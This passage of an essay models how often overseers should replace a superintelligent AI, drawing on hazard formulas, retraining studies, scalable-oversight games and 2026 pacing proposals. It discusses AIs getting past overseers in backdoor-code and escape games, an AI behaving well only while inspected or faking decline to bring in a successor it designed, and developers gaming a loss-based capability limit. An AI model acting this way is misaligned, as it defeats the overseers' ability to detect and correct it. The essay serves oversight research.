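The evidence on historical language models suggests that at least part of staleness levels off. A simple formula for a hazard that does so is

h(a) = c × (1 − e^(−a/s)),

where c is the ceiling and s sets how many years the hazard takes to approach it. The left side of the optimum condition is then

cs × (1 − (1 + T/s) × e^(−T/s)),

which rises with T but never reaches cs. If q is cs or more, no finite interval satisfies the condition, and the safest policy is never to redesign. The product cs has a simple meaning. It is the total hazard that humanity avoids by having a fresh system that ages instead of one that is already fully stale. If the redesign itself costs more than that, the fresh system can never repay it.

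Suppose the hazard starts to climb at the same rate as in the main example but levels off at 0.03% a year, with s = 30. Then cs is 0.009, just below q (0.01005), so a planned redesign is never worthwhile. If the hazard levels off at 0.05% a year instead, with s = 50, cs is 0.025 and the best interval is 69 years.

| Hazard | Best interval | Chance over 500 years, redesigning every 45 years | Chance if never redesigned |
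|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off at 0.03% a year | Never redesign | 83% | 87% |
| Levels off at 0.05% a year | 69 years | 82% | 80% |
| Keeps rising | 45 years | 80% | 29% |

So an overseer who doesn't know which row is right has good reason to choose a long but finite interval. In these examples, redesigning every 45 years adds at most four percentage points to the total risk if the hazard levels off, while never redesigning adds about 50 points if it doesn't.

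The most plausible course seemed to be a hazard that rises quickly at first and then slowly without stopping. Such a hazard always has a best replacement interval, though it may be long. For example, adding a slow rise of a tenth of the original k to the hazard that levels off at 0.03% changes the answer from never replacing the system to replacing it about every 81 years.

#### When new systems are the dangerous ones

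A new AI may be most dangerous in its first years, when it first meets real conditions and its hidden faults appear. Denardo and Fox (1966), in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate*, proved that it can't be optimal to plan a replacement for an age at which the failure rate is falling. This holds whether the aim is to minimise average cost per year or discounted cost.

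Suppose a system's hazard, h(T), is falling and has just reached the average for its generation, R(T). Next year its hazard will be below that average, so keeping the system will bring the average down. In this case, the condition h(T) = R(T) gives the worst time to replace the system, and the best time, if there is one, comes later.

Early faults also lengthen the best interval when the hazard eventually rises. If each new system in the main example carries an extra hazard that starts at 0.2% a year and fades over a few years, adding 0.4% in total, the effect is the same as raising q by 0.004. The best interval becomes 53 years.

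When something in the system breaks, such as its notes becoming corrupted, overseers may be able to choose between restoring a saved copy of the same AI and bringing in a successor. Belzunce, Martínez-Riquelme and colleagues (2026), in *Comparisons of policies based on relevation and replacement by a new one*, compare replacing a failed machine with a used one of the same age and replacing it with a new one. Whichever kind tends to last longer after the swap gives more time before the next failure. In an example where the hazard is neither steadily rising nor steadily falling, neither choice is better at every time horizon. For an AI, these results favour restoring the saved copy while the system's hazard is still falling.

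### A fixed calendar or signs of decline?

Overseers could redesign the system when its performance declines, rather than on a fixed schedule. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes retraining commercial models when the probability that the world has changed exceeds the cost of retraining divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. By the same rule, if a redesign carries a 1% risk and keeping an outdated system until the next opportunity to redesign carries a 4% risk, overseers should redesign once they are more than 25% sure that the system is outdated.

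Rules of this kind go badly wrong if they account for only the next period. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) proposes retraining when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining. With one-year periods, this rule would keep the AI in the main example until its hazard passed 1% a year, at age 1,000. A redesign carries its 1% risk only once but lowers the hazard for decades, so overseers have to spread that risk over all the years the successor will serve.

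Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, avoid this mistake by adding up costs over a whole series of periods. They minimise

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates of the model in use in each period).

α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. At α = 0.5, a retraining reduces total cost if it lowers the error rate by ten percentage points for more than five periods. The formula has the same structure as the risk calculation, with α in place of q and the error rate in place of h(a).

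They also derive a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. If training a model one period later never changes its error rate in any period by more than L, the best number of retrainings over N periods is at most

N − √(α / L).

On one synthetic dataset, this limit ruled out any retraining once α passed 0.96, while a schedule with perfect foresight stopped retraining at about 0.5. The limit is slightly too strict when every retraining saves more than it costs, because the best schedule then retrains in all N periods, which the formula forbids. For redesigning an AI, the limit is far too loose to help. In the main example, where L corresponds to k and α to q, it allows 468 redesigns over 500 years, but the best number is about 11.

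The practical method predicts a range of possible error rates for the current model and for models that don't exist yet. It uses a simple regression fitted to records of how earlier models performed on later data, with 21 measurements for each dataset. The inputs are when a model was trained, when it was tested, the time between the two and how much the data had shifted. The method then compares a pessimistic estimate (the 95th percentile) of the total cost with and without retraining, and picks the option with the lower estimate.

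Regol and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and photographs from wildlife cameras. Over a range of retraining costs, the method had the lowest total cost on six of the datasets. On flight delays, an earlier cost-based method called CARA did slightly better. On the electricity data, the new method retrained 0.1 times on average when the retraining cost was high and 2.5 times when it was low, while the schedule with perfect foresight retrained 0 and 5.6 times. A common statistical alarm for shifts in the data triggered one retraining on average in both cases, because it does not depend on cost. On one dataset, only a large error in α raised the new method's total cost by more than 1%.

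#### Why retraining costs are different from catastrophic risks

Unlike a permanent loss of control, a company's mistakes in retraining its models cause limited losses and can be corrected. A company that retrains too often loses money but can do better the next year, and it can withdraw a bad model.

The method also depends on regularly observing errors. A flight-delay model makes thousands of predictions, and the airline soon learns which were wrong, so it can see when the model's accuracy declines. An AI's overseers would have to forecast its scores on safety tests instead, and those forecasts would be useful only to the extent that the scores reflect the real danger.

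#### False alarms and missed changes

Even with plenty of data, retraining a model on a fixed schedule can work better than waiting for an alarm to signal a problem. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs on artificial data, records of network intrusions and records of loan defaults. Each policy could retrain a model at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and each retraining took effect only after a delay. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings and conditions changed abruptly, scheduled retraining gave 70% accuracy after the change on the artificial data, compared with 62% for an alarm that went off when errors passed a threshold and 61% for a statistical change detector. Under gradual change, the figures were 71%, 61% and 55%. The alarms did better only when conditions switched back and forth between two states, and that difference could have been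 due to chance.

The threshold alarm wasted most of its retrainings on random fluctuations. When retraining was quick, it retrained 11.7 times on average before the real change and not at all afterwards. The change detector retrained too little under gradual change, using only 30% of its allowed retrainings, because errors never jumped enough to set it off. A superintelligence may well go stale gradually too.

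These tests used a simple linear model that learned the right answers immediately. They also allowed a fixed number of retrainings, so a false alarm did harm by using one up. For an AI, each false alarm would directly add the risk p. Suppose a yearly review of the system in the main example gave a false alarm 5% of the time and never gave a true warning. Redesigns would then come every 20 years on average, but at irregular intervals, and the chance of keeping control for 500 years would be about 70%, compared with 74% for a regular 20-year schedule.

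When Dasari let the model keep learning from every new example, retraining gave no meaningful benefit in any of 54 comparisons with never retraining. This supports maintenance as a way to keep skills current. But the experiment measured only accuracy, and constant learning can also cause a system's dispositions to drift.

A reliable alarm would still help a lot if staleness comes in jumps, for instance when the institution in charge of the AI collapses. In another invented case, a new system has no hazard until some random moment, on average 50 years into its service, and then has a hazard of 0.2% a year. With p at 1%, the best fixed schedule replaces the system about every 27 years and gives a 66% chance of keeping control for 500 years. An alarm that always detected the jump at once would raise the chance to 90%, because overseers would redesign only after a jump.

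Dasari mentions combining a schedule with alarms as a direction for future work. For a superintelligence, it would be reasonable to combine a long fixed interval between redesigns with thorough reviews in between. A bad review result would lead to further examination, and to an early redesign only if the examination confirmed the problem. This would remove many of the false alarms but add some delay after a true one.

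### Why p and k can hardly be measured

All these calculations need values for p and k, which we will learn very slowly from experience. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of a rule for complications they have never seen. If none has occurred in n cases, the 95% upper limit for its probability is about 3/n. After 30 flawless redesigns, p could still be as high as about 10%. At one redesign every 45 years, those 30 redesigns would take 1,350 years. Getting the upper limit down to 1% would take about 300 redesigns, or 13,500 years. Redesigning more often would provide the evidence sooner, but it would also mean risking a failed redesign more often.

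Using the upper limit for p in the formula as a precaution can raise the total risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that this sort of caution may backfire when the figure goes into a further decision. With p = 10%, the best interval is 145 years. If p is really 1%, an interval that long lowers the chance of keeping control for 500 years from 80% to 67%, because the hazard of old age builds up by more than the risk of redesigning falls.

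Winkler and colleagues recommend making an honest estimate from all available information before any failure has occurred. For an AI, that information could include the results of trial designs and the record of weaker systems. Suppose overseers conclude that p is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and that k is 0.00001 as before. The best interval is then about 70 years, with an average chance of 67%. An interval of 45 years gives 65%, so here too a moderate error in the interval does little harm.

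Estimating k is no easier. If one system has served 45 years without a catastrophe, the same 95% standard allows a k of up to 0.003, about 300 times the value in the example. The best interval would then be 2.6 years. But the record is also consistent with a k of zero, in which case it would be best never to redesign. Running a thousand copies at once, which might work for light bulbs, wouldn't settle the value of k, because the copies share the same flaws and none of them would face the next decade's conditions any sooner.

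Engineers face a milder form of this problem. Niu (2026), in *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects*, explains that very reliable products fail too rarely in a limited test for anyone to learn much from their failures. Engineers therefore measure gradual decline. For a hydraulic pump, they might record leakage, vibration and outlet pressure, estimate when one of these will cross a failure threshold, and plan the replacement around that estimate. The measurements can also show how much of the decline comes from shocks that affect every part at once.

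Repeated safety tests could measure how an AI declines over time, and they would probably work for outdated knowledge and clumsy judgement, which a system has no reason to conceal. But an AI, unlike a pump, may behave well only because someone is inspecting it, so the tests could show no decline when the danger was greatest. An AI could also fake a decline if it wanted to bring a successor of its own design into service.

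Overseers could estimate how often their tests miss hidden goals by planting such goals in copies of the system and counting how many the tests catch. If the tests caught 90 of 100, the detection rate would be 90%, but only for the kinds of hidden goal that someone had thought to plant.

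## Are many small redesigns safer than a few large ones?

In the main example, the best interval is about 45 years if a redesign carries the same risk however long humanity has waited for it. This assumption may be too optimistic, because the old AI helps to check its successor. After 45 years the successor could be far more capable than the AI checking it, whereas after one year the two would be nearly equal. If overseers miss more when the gap is wider, longer intervals make each redesign more dangerous, though there are fewer of them.

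### When waiting makes a redesign riskier

Suppose the per-redesign risk has a fixed part, p₀, and a part proportional to the interval, so that p = p₀ + bT. For small risks, the risk per year is then

p₀/T + b + kT/2.

The new part adds b to each year's risk whatever the interval, so the best interval doesn't change. Ten redesigns 50 years apart and 25 redesigns 20 years apart both cover five centuries of progress, and that progress adds the same risk in both cases.

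The best interval does get shorter if the extra risk grows with the square of the wait. With p = p₀ + cT², the risk per year is p₀/T + (c + k/2)T, which is lowest at

T* = √(p₀ / (c + k/2)).

If p₀ is 1%, k is 0.00001 as before and c is 0.000005 (another invented value), the best interval falls from about 45 years to about 32. A redesign then carries a risk of 1.5% after 32 years and 2% after 45. The chance of keeping control for 500 years is 73% with the shorter interval and 71% with the longer one, so overseers who ignored the gap would reduce their chance only slightly. Waiting 100 years each time would lower the chance to 57%, and redesigning every year would still lower it to less than 1%.

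If the extra risk grows more slowly than the interval, for example with its square root, the best interval is longer than 45 years, because one large step then adds less risk than several small ones. If p₀ is zero and the extra risk grows with the square of the interval, the formula gives an interval of zero, which means continuous tiny redesigns. The case for small steps therefore depends on how much risk even the smallest redesign carries and how fast the risk grows with the interval.

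### Oversight as a contest

To measure how oversight depends on the gap, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. They rated the models on the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rank players. Each model has a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and two ratings for each game, one as overseer (E_G) and one as the overseen system (E_H). The overseer wins with probability

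1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91%.

In their model, an AI's skill at a game depends on its general ability in three phases. Below some level of general ability, the AI can't play at all. Above a higher level, it plays perfectly and gains nothing from being cleverer, as with noughts and crosses. In between, skill rises in a straight line, and the slope is the number of game points that each point of general ability adds. Results from a simple counting game roughly confirmed this shape.

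They then used four games that resemble real oversight:

| Game | Overseer's task | Who improves with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Mainly the overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | Both, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden flaw | Both, the overseen system faster | 10.0% |
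| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Mainly the overseer | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. All four figures are also extrapolations to a gap of 400 points, since the general ratings of the models in the experiments spanned only 274 points (1103 to 1377).

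### How many steps are best?

An overseer that can't check a much more capable system directly might be able to check a slightly more capable one, which would then check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Let G be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and D the gap in their game ratings. If both slopes are 1 and the n steps are equal, the chance of success is

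(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n).

The difference G − D is the overseer's lead over an opponent of equal general ability. Suppose G is 800 and D is 0. The final system is much cleverer than the first overseer, but only as good at getting past oversight as the overseer is at stopping it, so a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the overseer has a 400-point lead at each and wins each one 91% of the time, so both succeed 83% of the time. Five steps all succeed 88% of the time, but eight only 87%.

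Adding steps makes each one easier, but even an overseer facing an opponent of equal ability fails about 1% of the time here. By 65 steps, these small risks have brought the overall chance of success back down to 50%. When the overseer's lead is large, the best number of steps for crossing a total gap of G points is close to G × ln(10)/400, or about 174 points per step.

| Overseer's lead at equal ability (G = 800) | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 8 steps |
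|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

One step is best in the last row, and whenever the overseen system has the advantage at equal ability. Let B = 10^((D − G)/400), which is at least 1 in these cases, and y = 10^(G/(400n)). One step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + Byⁿ), and n steps with probability 1/(1 + By)ⁿ. Expanding (1 + By)ⁿ gives 1 + Bⁿyⁿ plus other positive terms. Since Bⁿ is at least as large as B, this is greater than 1 + Byⁿ, so several steps are less likely to succeed than one. Engels and colleagues proved this for equal sides and for very large advantages, and found the same pattern numerically in between.

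An overseer that loses at least half its contests against equals does better with one large redesign than with a series of small ones, though its chances are poor either way.

When the slopes differ, the side with the advantage can change as AI improves. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers improve faster, so the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for moderate gaps, but the overseen systems eventually overtake the overseers and one step becomes best. A policy of small redesigns could therefore work for several generations and then become the worse choice.

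### Adding time to the contest

The contest model includes no downside to waiting. Engels and colleagues use the half-life formula to consider repeated rounds of oversight, but they treat the risk of a round and the time between rounds as separate. If designers' abilities keep rising while the old AI is in use, a longer wait also makes the next round riskier.

To combine the two models, suppose the overseer always leads by 800 points at equal ability, each successor incorporates all the progress since the last redesign, and the hazard of an ageing system rises as in the main example. A redesign that adds no ability then has a risk of 0.99%, almost the same as the 1% used before. The growth rates below are invented.

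| Growth in ability per year | Best interval | Chance of keeping control for 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 years | 80% |
| 1 point | 44 years | 77% |
| 5 points | 29 years | 63% |
| 20 points | 9 years | 21% |

Faster growth favours more frequent redesigns, as the objection claims, but it also raises the total risk so much that even perfect timing can't make up for it. How much ability overseers let each successor gain may matter more than how often they replace the system.

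Designers who wait a long time between redesigns don't have to accept a large jump in capability. After 45 years, they could build a successor that has current knowledge and corrected faults but is only slightly more capable than the old AI. This would leave a larger capability lag, and so a higher hazard in service. They could also build several intermediate systems within a short time, have each check the next, and put only the last into service. This would keep the gaps between systems small and the intervals between replacements long, although every intermediate system would bring some risk.

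The success rates for several steps are calculated from experiments that tested only one step at a time. Prompts told the models to act against their overseers, and an AI that had acquired such a goal in training might behave differently. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent. In the five-step example, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time, which gives a total of 88%. If one shared weakness decided all five outcomes, the total would be 97.5%. But it could also be lower than 88% if each imperfect check left the next overseer slightly worse at its job.

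### Stepping stones in training

Other researchers have tested small steps by using weak models to train stronger ones. In a chess puzzle experiment in OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a strong model learned from a weaker model's answers. It reached a smaller share of its potential when the gap between the two models was wider. Passing the training through two intermediate models helped substantially, especially for the largest strong models.

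The same method helped only slightly on language tasks, and it didn't help at all when models learned to predict which answers people prefer. In those cases, a wider gap between the weak model and the student hadn't reduced the share of its potential that the student reached, so smaller steps had little room to help. Larger students even copied fewer of the weak model's mistakes.

A newer training method gave the opposite result to the chess experiment. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, with the teacher scoring the student's own attempts word by word. The largest model reached 77.7% accuracy when the smallest taught it directly, and 76.8% when the teaching passed through three intermediate sizes. All eight chains scored slightly lower than direct teaching, and longer chains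 did slightly worse than shorter ones.

Yet a teacher closer in size to its student could help a great deal. The largest student reached 87.3% when its teacher was a model of its own size that had been trained on problems with known answers. The intermediate teachers in the chains had no such training, and everything they had learned about the task came from the smallest model. This suggests that an extra generation of AI makes oversight safer only if it learns something its predecessor didn't know. It might do so over years of service, but might not if it is one of several intermediate systems built in quick succession.

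The training method also affected how much the gap mattered. When students first copied the smallest model's written solutions, later accuracy fell by 6.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter student and by 19.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. These experiments measured mathematical skill, which a system can gain without becoming more obedient.

Two older studies address safety more directly. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), adding an intermediate model consistently lowered the strong model's deception scores, perhaps because its knowledge covered some cases that the weak model's didn't. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found that an intermediate model reduced how much of the weak teacher's poor performance passed to the strong model, but too much still got through. A chain of overseers is least likely to help where they all miss the same problems.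 According to *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), training by a weaker model can fail when the strong model is confidently wrong about the cases its supervisor can't judge.

### Do more capable overseers catch more?

Small steps help only if each new overseer is better at overseeing than the last. Across nine models, *The Oversight Gap* (2026) did not find that more capable safety monitors missed less, though a sample this small could reveal only a large effect. If successors became more capable but no better at overseeing, the final one would have an overseer no better than the first overseer, and the earlier steps would only have added risk.

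Help from other AIs can make up for some of an overseer's weakness. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In some trials, the judge also heard from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. Compared with hearing only the stronger model's defence of its answer, debate with the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and had no effect in the other two.

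The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. Overseers can measure both conditions before a redesign, at least on problems with known answers. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so an overseer with little time might get most of the benefit from a single independent critique.

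The right oversight method may depend on the size of the gap between overseer and AI. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked through their disagreements together. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but lowered stronger judges' results by about 3%. Overseers who redesign rarely may therefore need different methods from those who redesign often. People may also remain useful as judges for longer than their abilities suggest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges corrected their views during debates, while weaker AI judges facing the same debater did not.

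Some methods can work even when each overseer is unreliable. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) kept a stronger agent's rate of violations close to a chosen target by combining weaker overseers and adjusting their strictness after each outcome. This works for errors that people notice and survive, but it can't limit the risk of permanently losing control, because there would be no later decision to adjust.

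### Handing over oversight in stages

At some point, human overseers would have to leave most of the checking to AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends doing this when AI is only slightly more capable than the job requires. Less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming against their makers. People could also hand over only some tasks. If an AI were reliable at testing successors but poor at strategy, for example, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later system was good enough.

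Ideally, the first trusted AIs will make their successors more trustworthy as well as more capable. Redwood Research calls a starting point from which this happens a "Basin of Good Deference". The process resembles the drift pattern in which each generation corrects part of the error it inherits. If such a basin exists, many small redesigns could be fairly safe, and early ones might reduce the risk of later ones. If the first AI starts outside it, more generations could make matters worse. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but less sure how easy it is to reach.

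How much work it takes to stay in the basin is uncertain. Keeping AI trustworthy might need almost no extra effort, or ten times as much as making it more capable. The post puts the chance above 90% that AIs with a good start would manage the risks if they had a small or moderate lead over outside threats, such as one month. This is a personal estimate for the first handover to AI, so it is weak evidence about keeping control for centuries.

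*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* states a related condition, that safety work must either outpace the growth of capability or restrain it at every stage. On that view, fixing a step size in advance makes little sense. Overseers should allow a larger step only when their methods for checking it have improved enough, and that could take much longer for some generations than for others.

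### Practice and time to check

Overseers can learn from each redesign, an advantage of frequent redesigns that the contest formula leaves out. They see which tests predicted later behaviour and which faults they missed. Suppose the first redesign carries a 1% risk, and each doubling of the number of redesigns lowers the risk of the next by 20%. With the hazard of ageing from the main example, the best interval between redesigns over 500 years falls from 45 to about 28 years, and the chance of keeping control rises from 80% to 85%. Learning helps most with yearly redesigns, raising the chance of keeping control from 0.7% to 37%, but redesigning every few decades is still far safer.

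But frequent redesigns leave less time to check each successor, which favours longer intervals. If haste adds a risk to each redesign of 10% divided by the interval in years, a yearly redesign carries an extra 10% and one every 50 years an extra 0.2%. The best interval then rises from 45 to about 53 years. This assumes that overseers use the whole interval to prepare, because a longer interval gives them no more time if they start only in the final year.

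AI could do much of the checking faster than people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which nine AI agents looked for better ways to use a weak model to train a strong one. Within five days, the agents' best method recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, while two researchers who spent seven days tuning earlier methods recovered 23%. But one of the agents' leading methods brought no clear improvement when the team tried it on a production model.

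Progress of this kind depends on having a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that its results cover only failures that existing tests can measure and may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Studying whether a successor will stay corrigible for decades is research of that open-ended kind. Some of the evidence can come only from watching a system through real changes of government or technology, and faster computers don't make those happen sooner.

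Organisations may also fail to use the checks available to them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight achieved, since organisations may skip checks because of cost or negligence. Every redesign, however small, is another occasion when they might do so. A redesign can also change the checks themselves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out that a revised system that selects future successors may relax the standards for accepting them, so its overseers must test its guarantees again. That work is part of the fixed risk p₀, and making the steps smaller doesn't remove it.

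Overseers can get some of the practice without the full risk by redesigning weaker systems often and the superintelligence rarely. They could, for instance, build a new generation of limited AIs every two years and try out their tests on planted faults. The results would be most useful if they showed how the detection rate falls as the gap widens, because that would help estimate c, which determines how much shorter the interval should be.

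## Could competing developers agree to redesign less often?

The calculations so far assume a single superintelligence whose overseers can freely choose how often to replace it. But today's developers compete, and one that waited decades between redesigns would soon be running a system far behind its rivals'. Waiting also wouldn't protect it from a loss of control at another company. Competitors would therefore have to agree on a limit to how often they redesign, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

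### Why restraint by one developer achieves little

Suppose five developers each redesign their systems every year, each redesign carries a 1% chance of losing control, and a loss of control at any developer harms everyone. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The half-life of control falls from 69 years with one developer to about 14 with five.

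Suppose one of the five developers switches to the 45-year interval from the main example. Its own risk, counting both redesign and service, falls from about 1% a year to 0.045%, but the joint risk falls only from 4.9% to about 4.0%. If all five switched, the joint risk would be about 0.22% a year. Even then, the chance of keeping control for 500 years would be only 33%, compared with 80% for a single developer, so having fewer developers would also help. The joint risk would be lower than these figures if the developers' systems shared the same flaws, because losses of control would then tend to happen together.

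Capability lag also matters more when there are rivals. In the earlier example, the attackers' yearly chance of causing a catastrophe doubled every ten years and reached 1% after a century. If they used AIs that a rival redesigned every year, the chance might double every two years and reach 1% after 20 years. A slow developer would also lose customers and investment to faster ones, which would add to the kind of selection among AI lineages that Harris models.

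### When would both sides hold back?

The table below shows the results for two developers, A and B, in invented units, with A's result first in each cell. If both redesign slowly, each gets 0. Each developer that redesigns fast adds a risk of disaster that lowers both results by 3. If only one redesigns fast, it also gains 5 from its lead and the other loses 5.

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
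| A slow | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| A fast | 2, −8 | −6, −6 |

A and B each do better by redesigning fast, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both end up at −6, although both would prefer 0.

Let g be the gain from a lead and c the loss that each fast developer causes to itself and to the other. Mutual restraint is stable without enforcement if c is at least as large as g. For example, if c were 3 and the lead were worth only 2, a developer that broke away from a slow rival would get −1 instead of 0. But if falling behind still meant a further loss of 5, each developer would go fast if it expected the other to, because −6 is better than −8. Mutual restraint and mutual speed would then both be stable, and developers who want restraint would mainly need assurance that the other is holding back.

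A developer's choice depends on c, how dangerous it believes a redesign to be. If it thinks a redesign is a tenth as dangerous as its rival does, it may race for a lead that the rival would consider worthless. People in the field disagree about the danger by at least that much. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown.

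If developers face the same choice every year, the threat of retaliation can hold an agreement together even when g is larger than c. Suppose each developer goes fast permanently once it catches the other cheating. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to next year relative to this year, and m the number of years before cheating comes to light. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

δ^m ≥ (g − c) / (g + c).

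With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is 0.25. At δ = 0.9, the agreement holds if inspectors discover cheating within 13 years. If a lead were worth 20 instead of 5, inspectors would have only two years. If a short lead let the cheater win outright, for instance by disabling its rival's systems, the rival could not retaliate in a later round, so only inspections that caught cheating before it succeeded would help.

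Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In terms of the table, this reduces what a developer loses by being careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence to have this influence, which pushes others to race too.

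### What the 2026 proposals would change

Several proposals to slow AI development appeared in 2026. None sets a minimum number of years between redesigns, and the delays they discuss last weeks or months. The proposals are meant to make the development of more capable AI safe, not to minimise the number of AI generations over several centuries.

#### A waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for developers to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The second essay, from November, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposes legislation that would include a waiting period before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government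 agency could lengthen it.

A waiting period delays the next generation by less than its length might suggest. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that the total delay is little more than two waiting periods, however many generations come before superintelligence. The delay is this small because developers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from versions of the same model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

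The waiting period also doesn't remove any generations. If p stayed the same, humanity would face the same redesign risks a few months later. The total risk would fall only if overseers used the time to make each redesign safer, which is what Amodei has in mind. Even if every wait delayed the next model by its full length, OpenAI's average gap between releases would grow only from 67 days to between four and five months. Two or three releases a year is still about a hundred times the rate in the 45-year example.

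Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate and considers a case in which six more generations of Claude, with waits totalling 84 days, lead to dangerous levels of capability. Lifland calls the wait's effect "non-negligible" and values the practice it would give, but would prefer developers to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown Lifland thinks necessary, so slowing down in one country wouldn't be enough.

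#### A limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to developers that broke the rules.

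Such limits would control the gap in ability between an AI and its overseers. In the contest model of oversight, growth in that gap did more damage than badly timed redesigns, so the gap may be the more useful thing to limit. But a developer could still replace its system every month without exceeding the limit, and each replacement would carry the risk p.

OpenAI has suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The logarithm of perplexity is the *pretraining loss*, and lower values of both are better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for perplexity as a measure that developers could compare. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that publishing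 OpenAI's figures helps its competitors see where it stands.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. First, it doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

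The second problem is that developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push them to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Kaplan's post, that developers could spend the time below the limit finding better ways to train.

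Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is the most relevant to how often developers replace their systems, because it helps determine how soon they can build the next generation.

#### A letter and a compact

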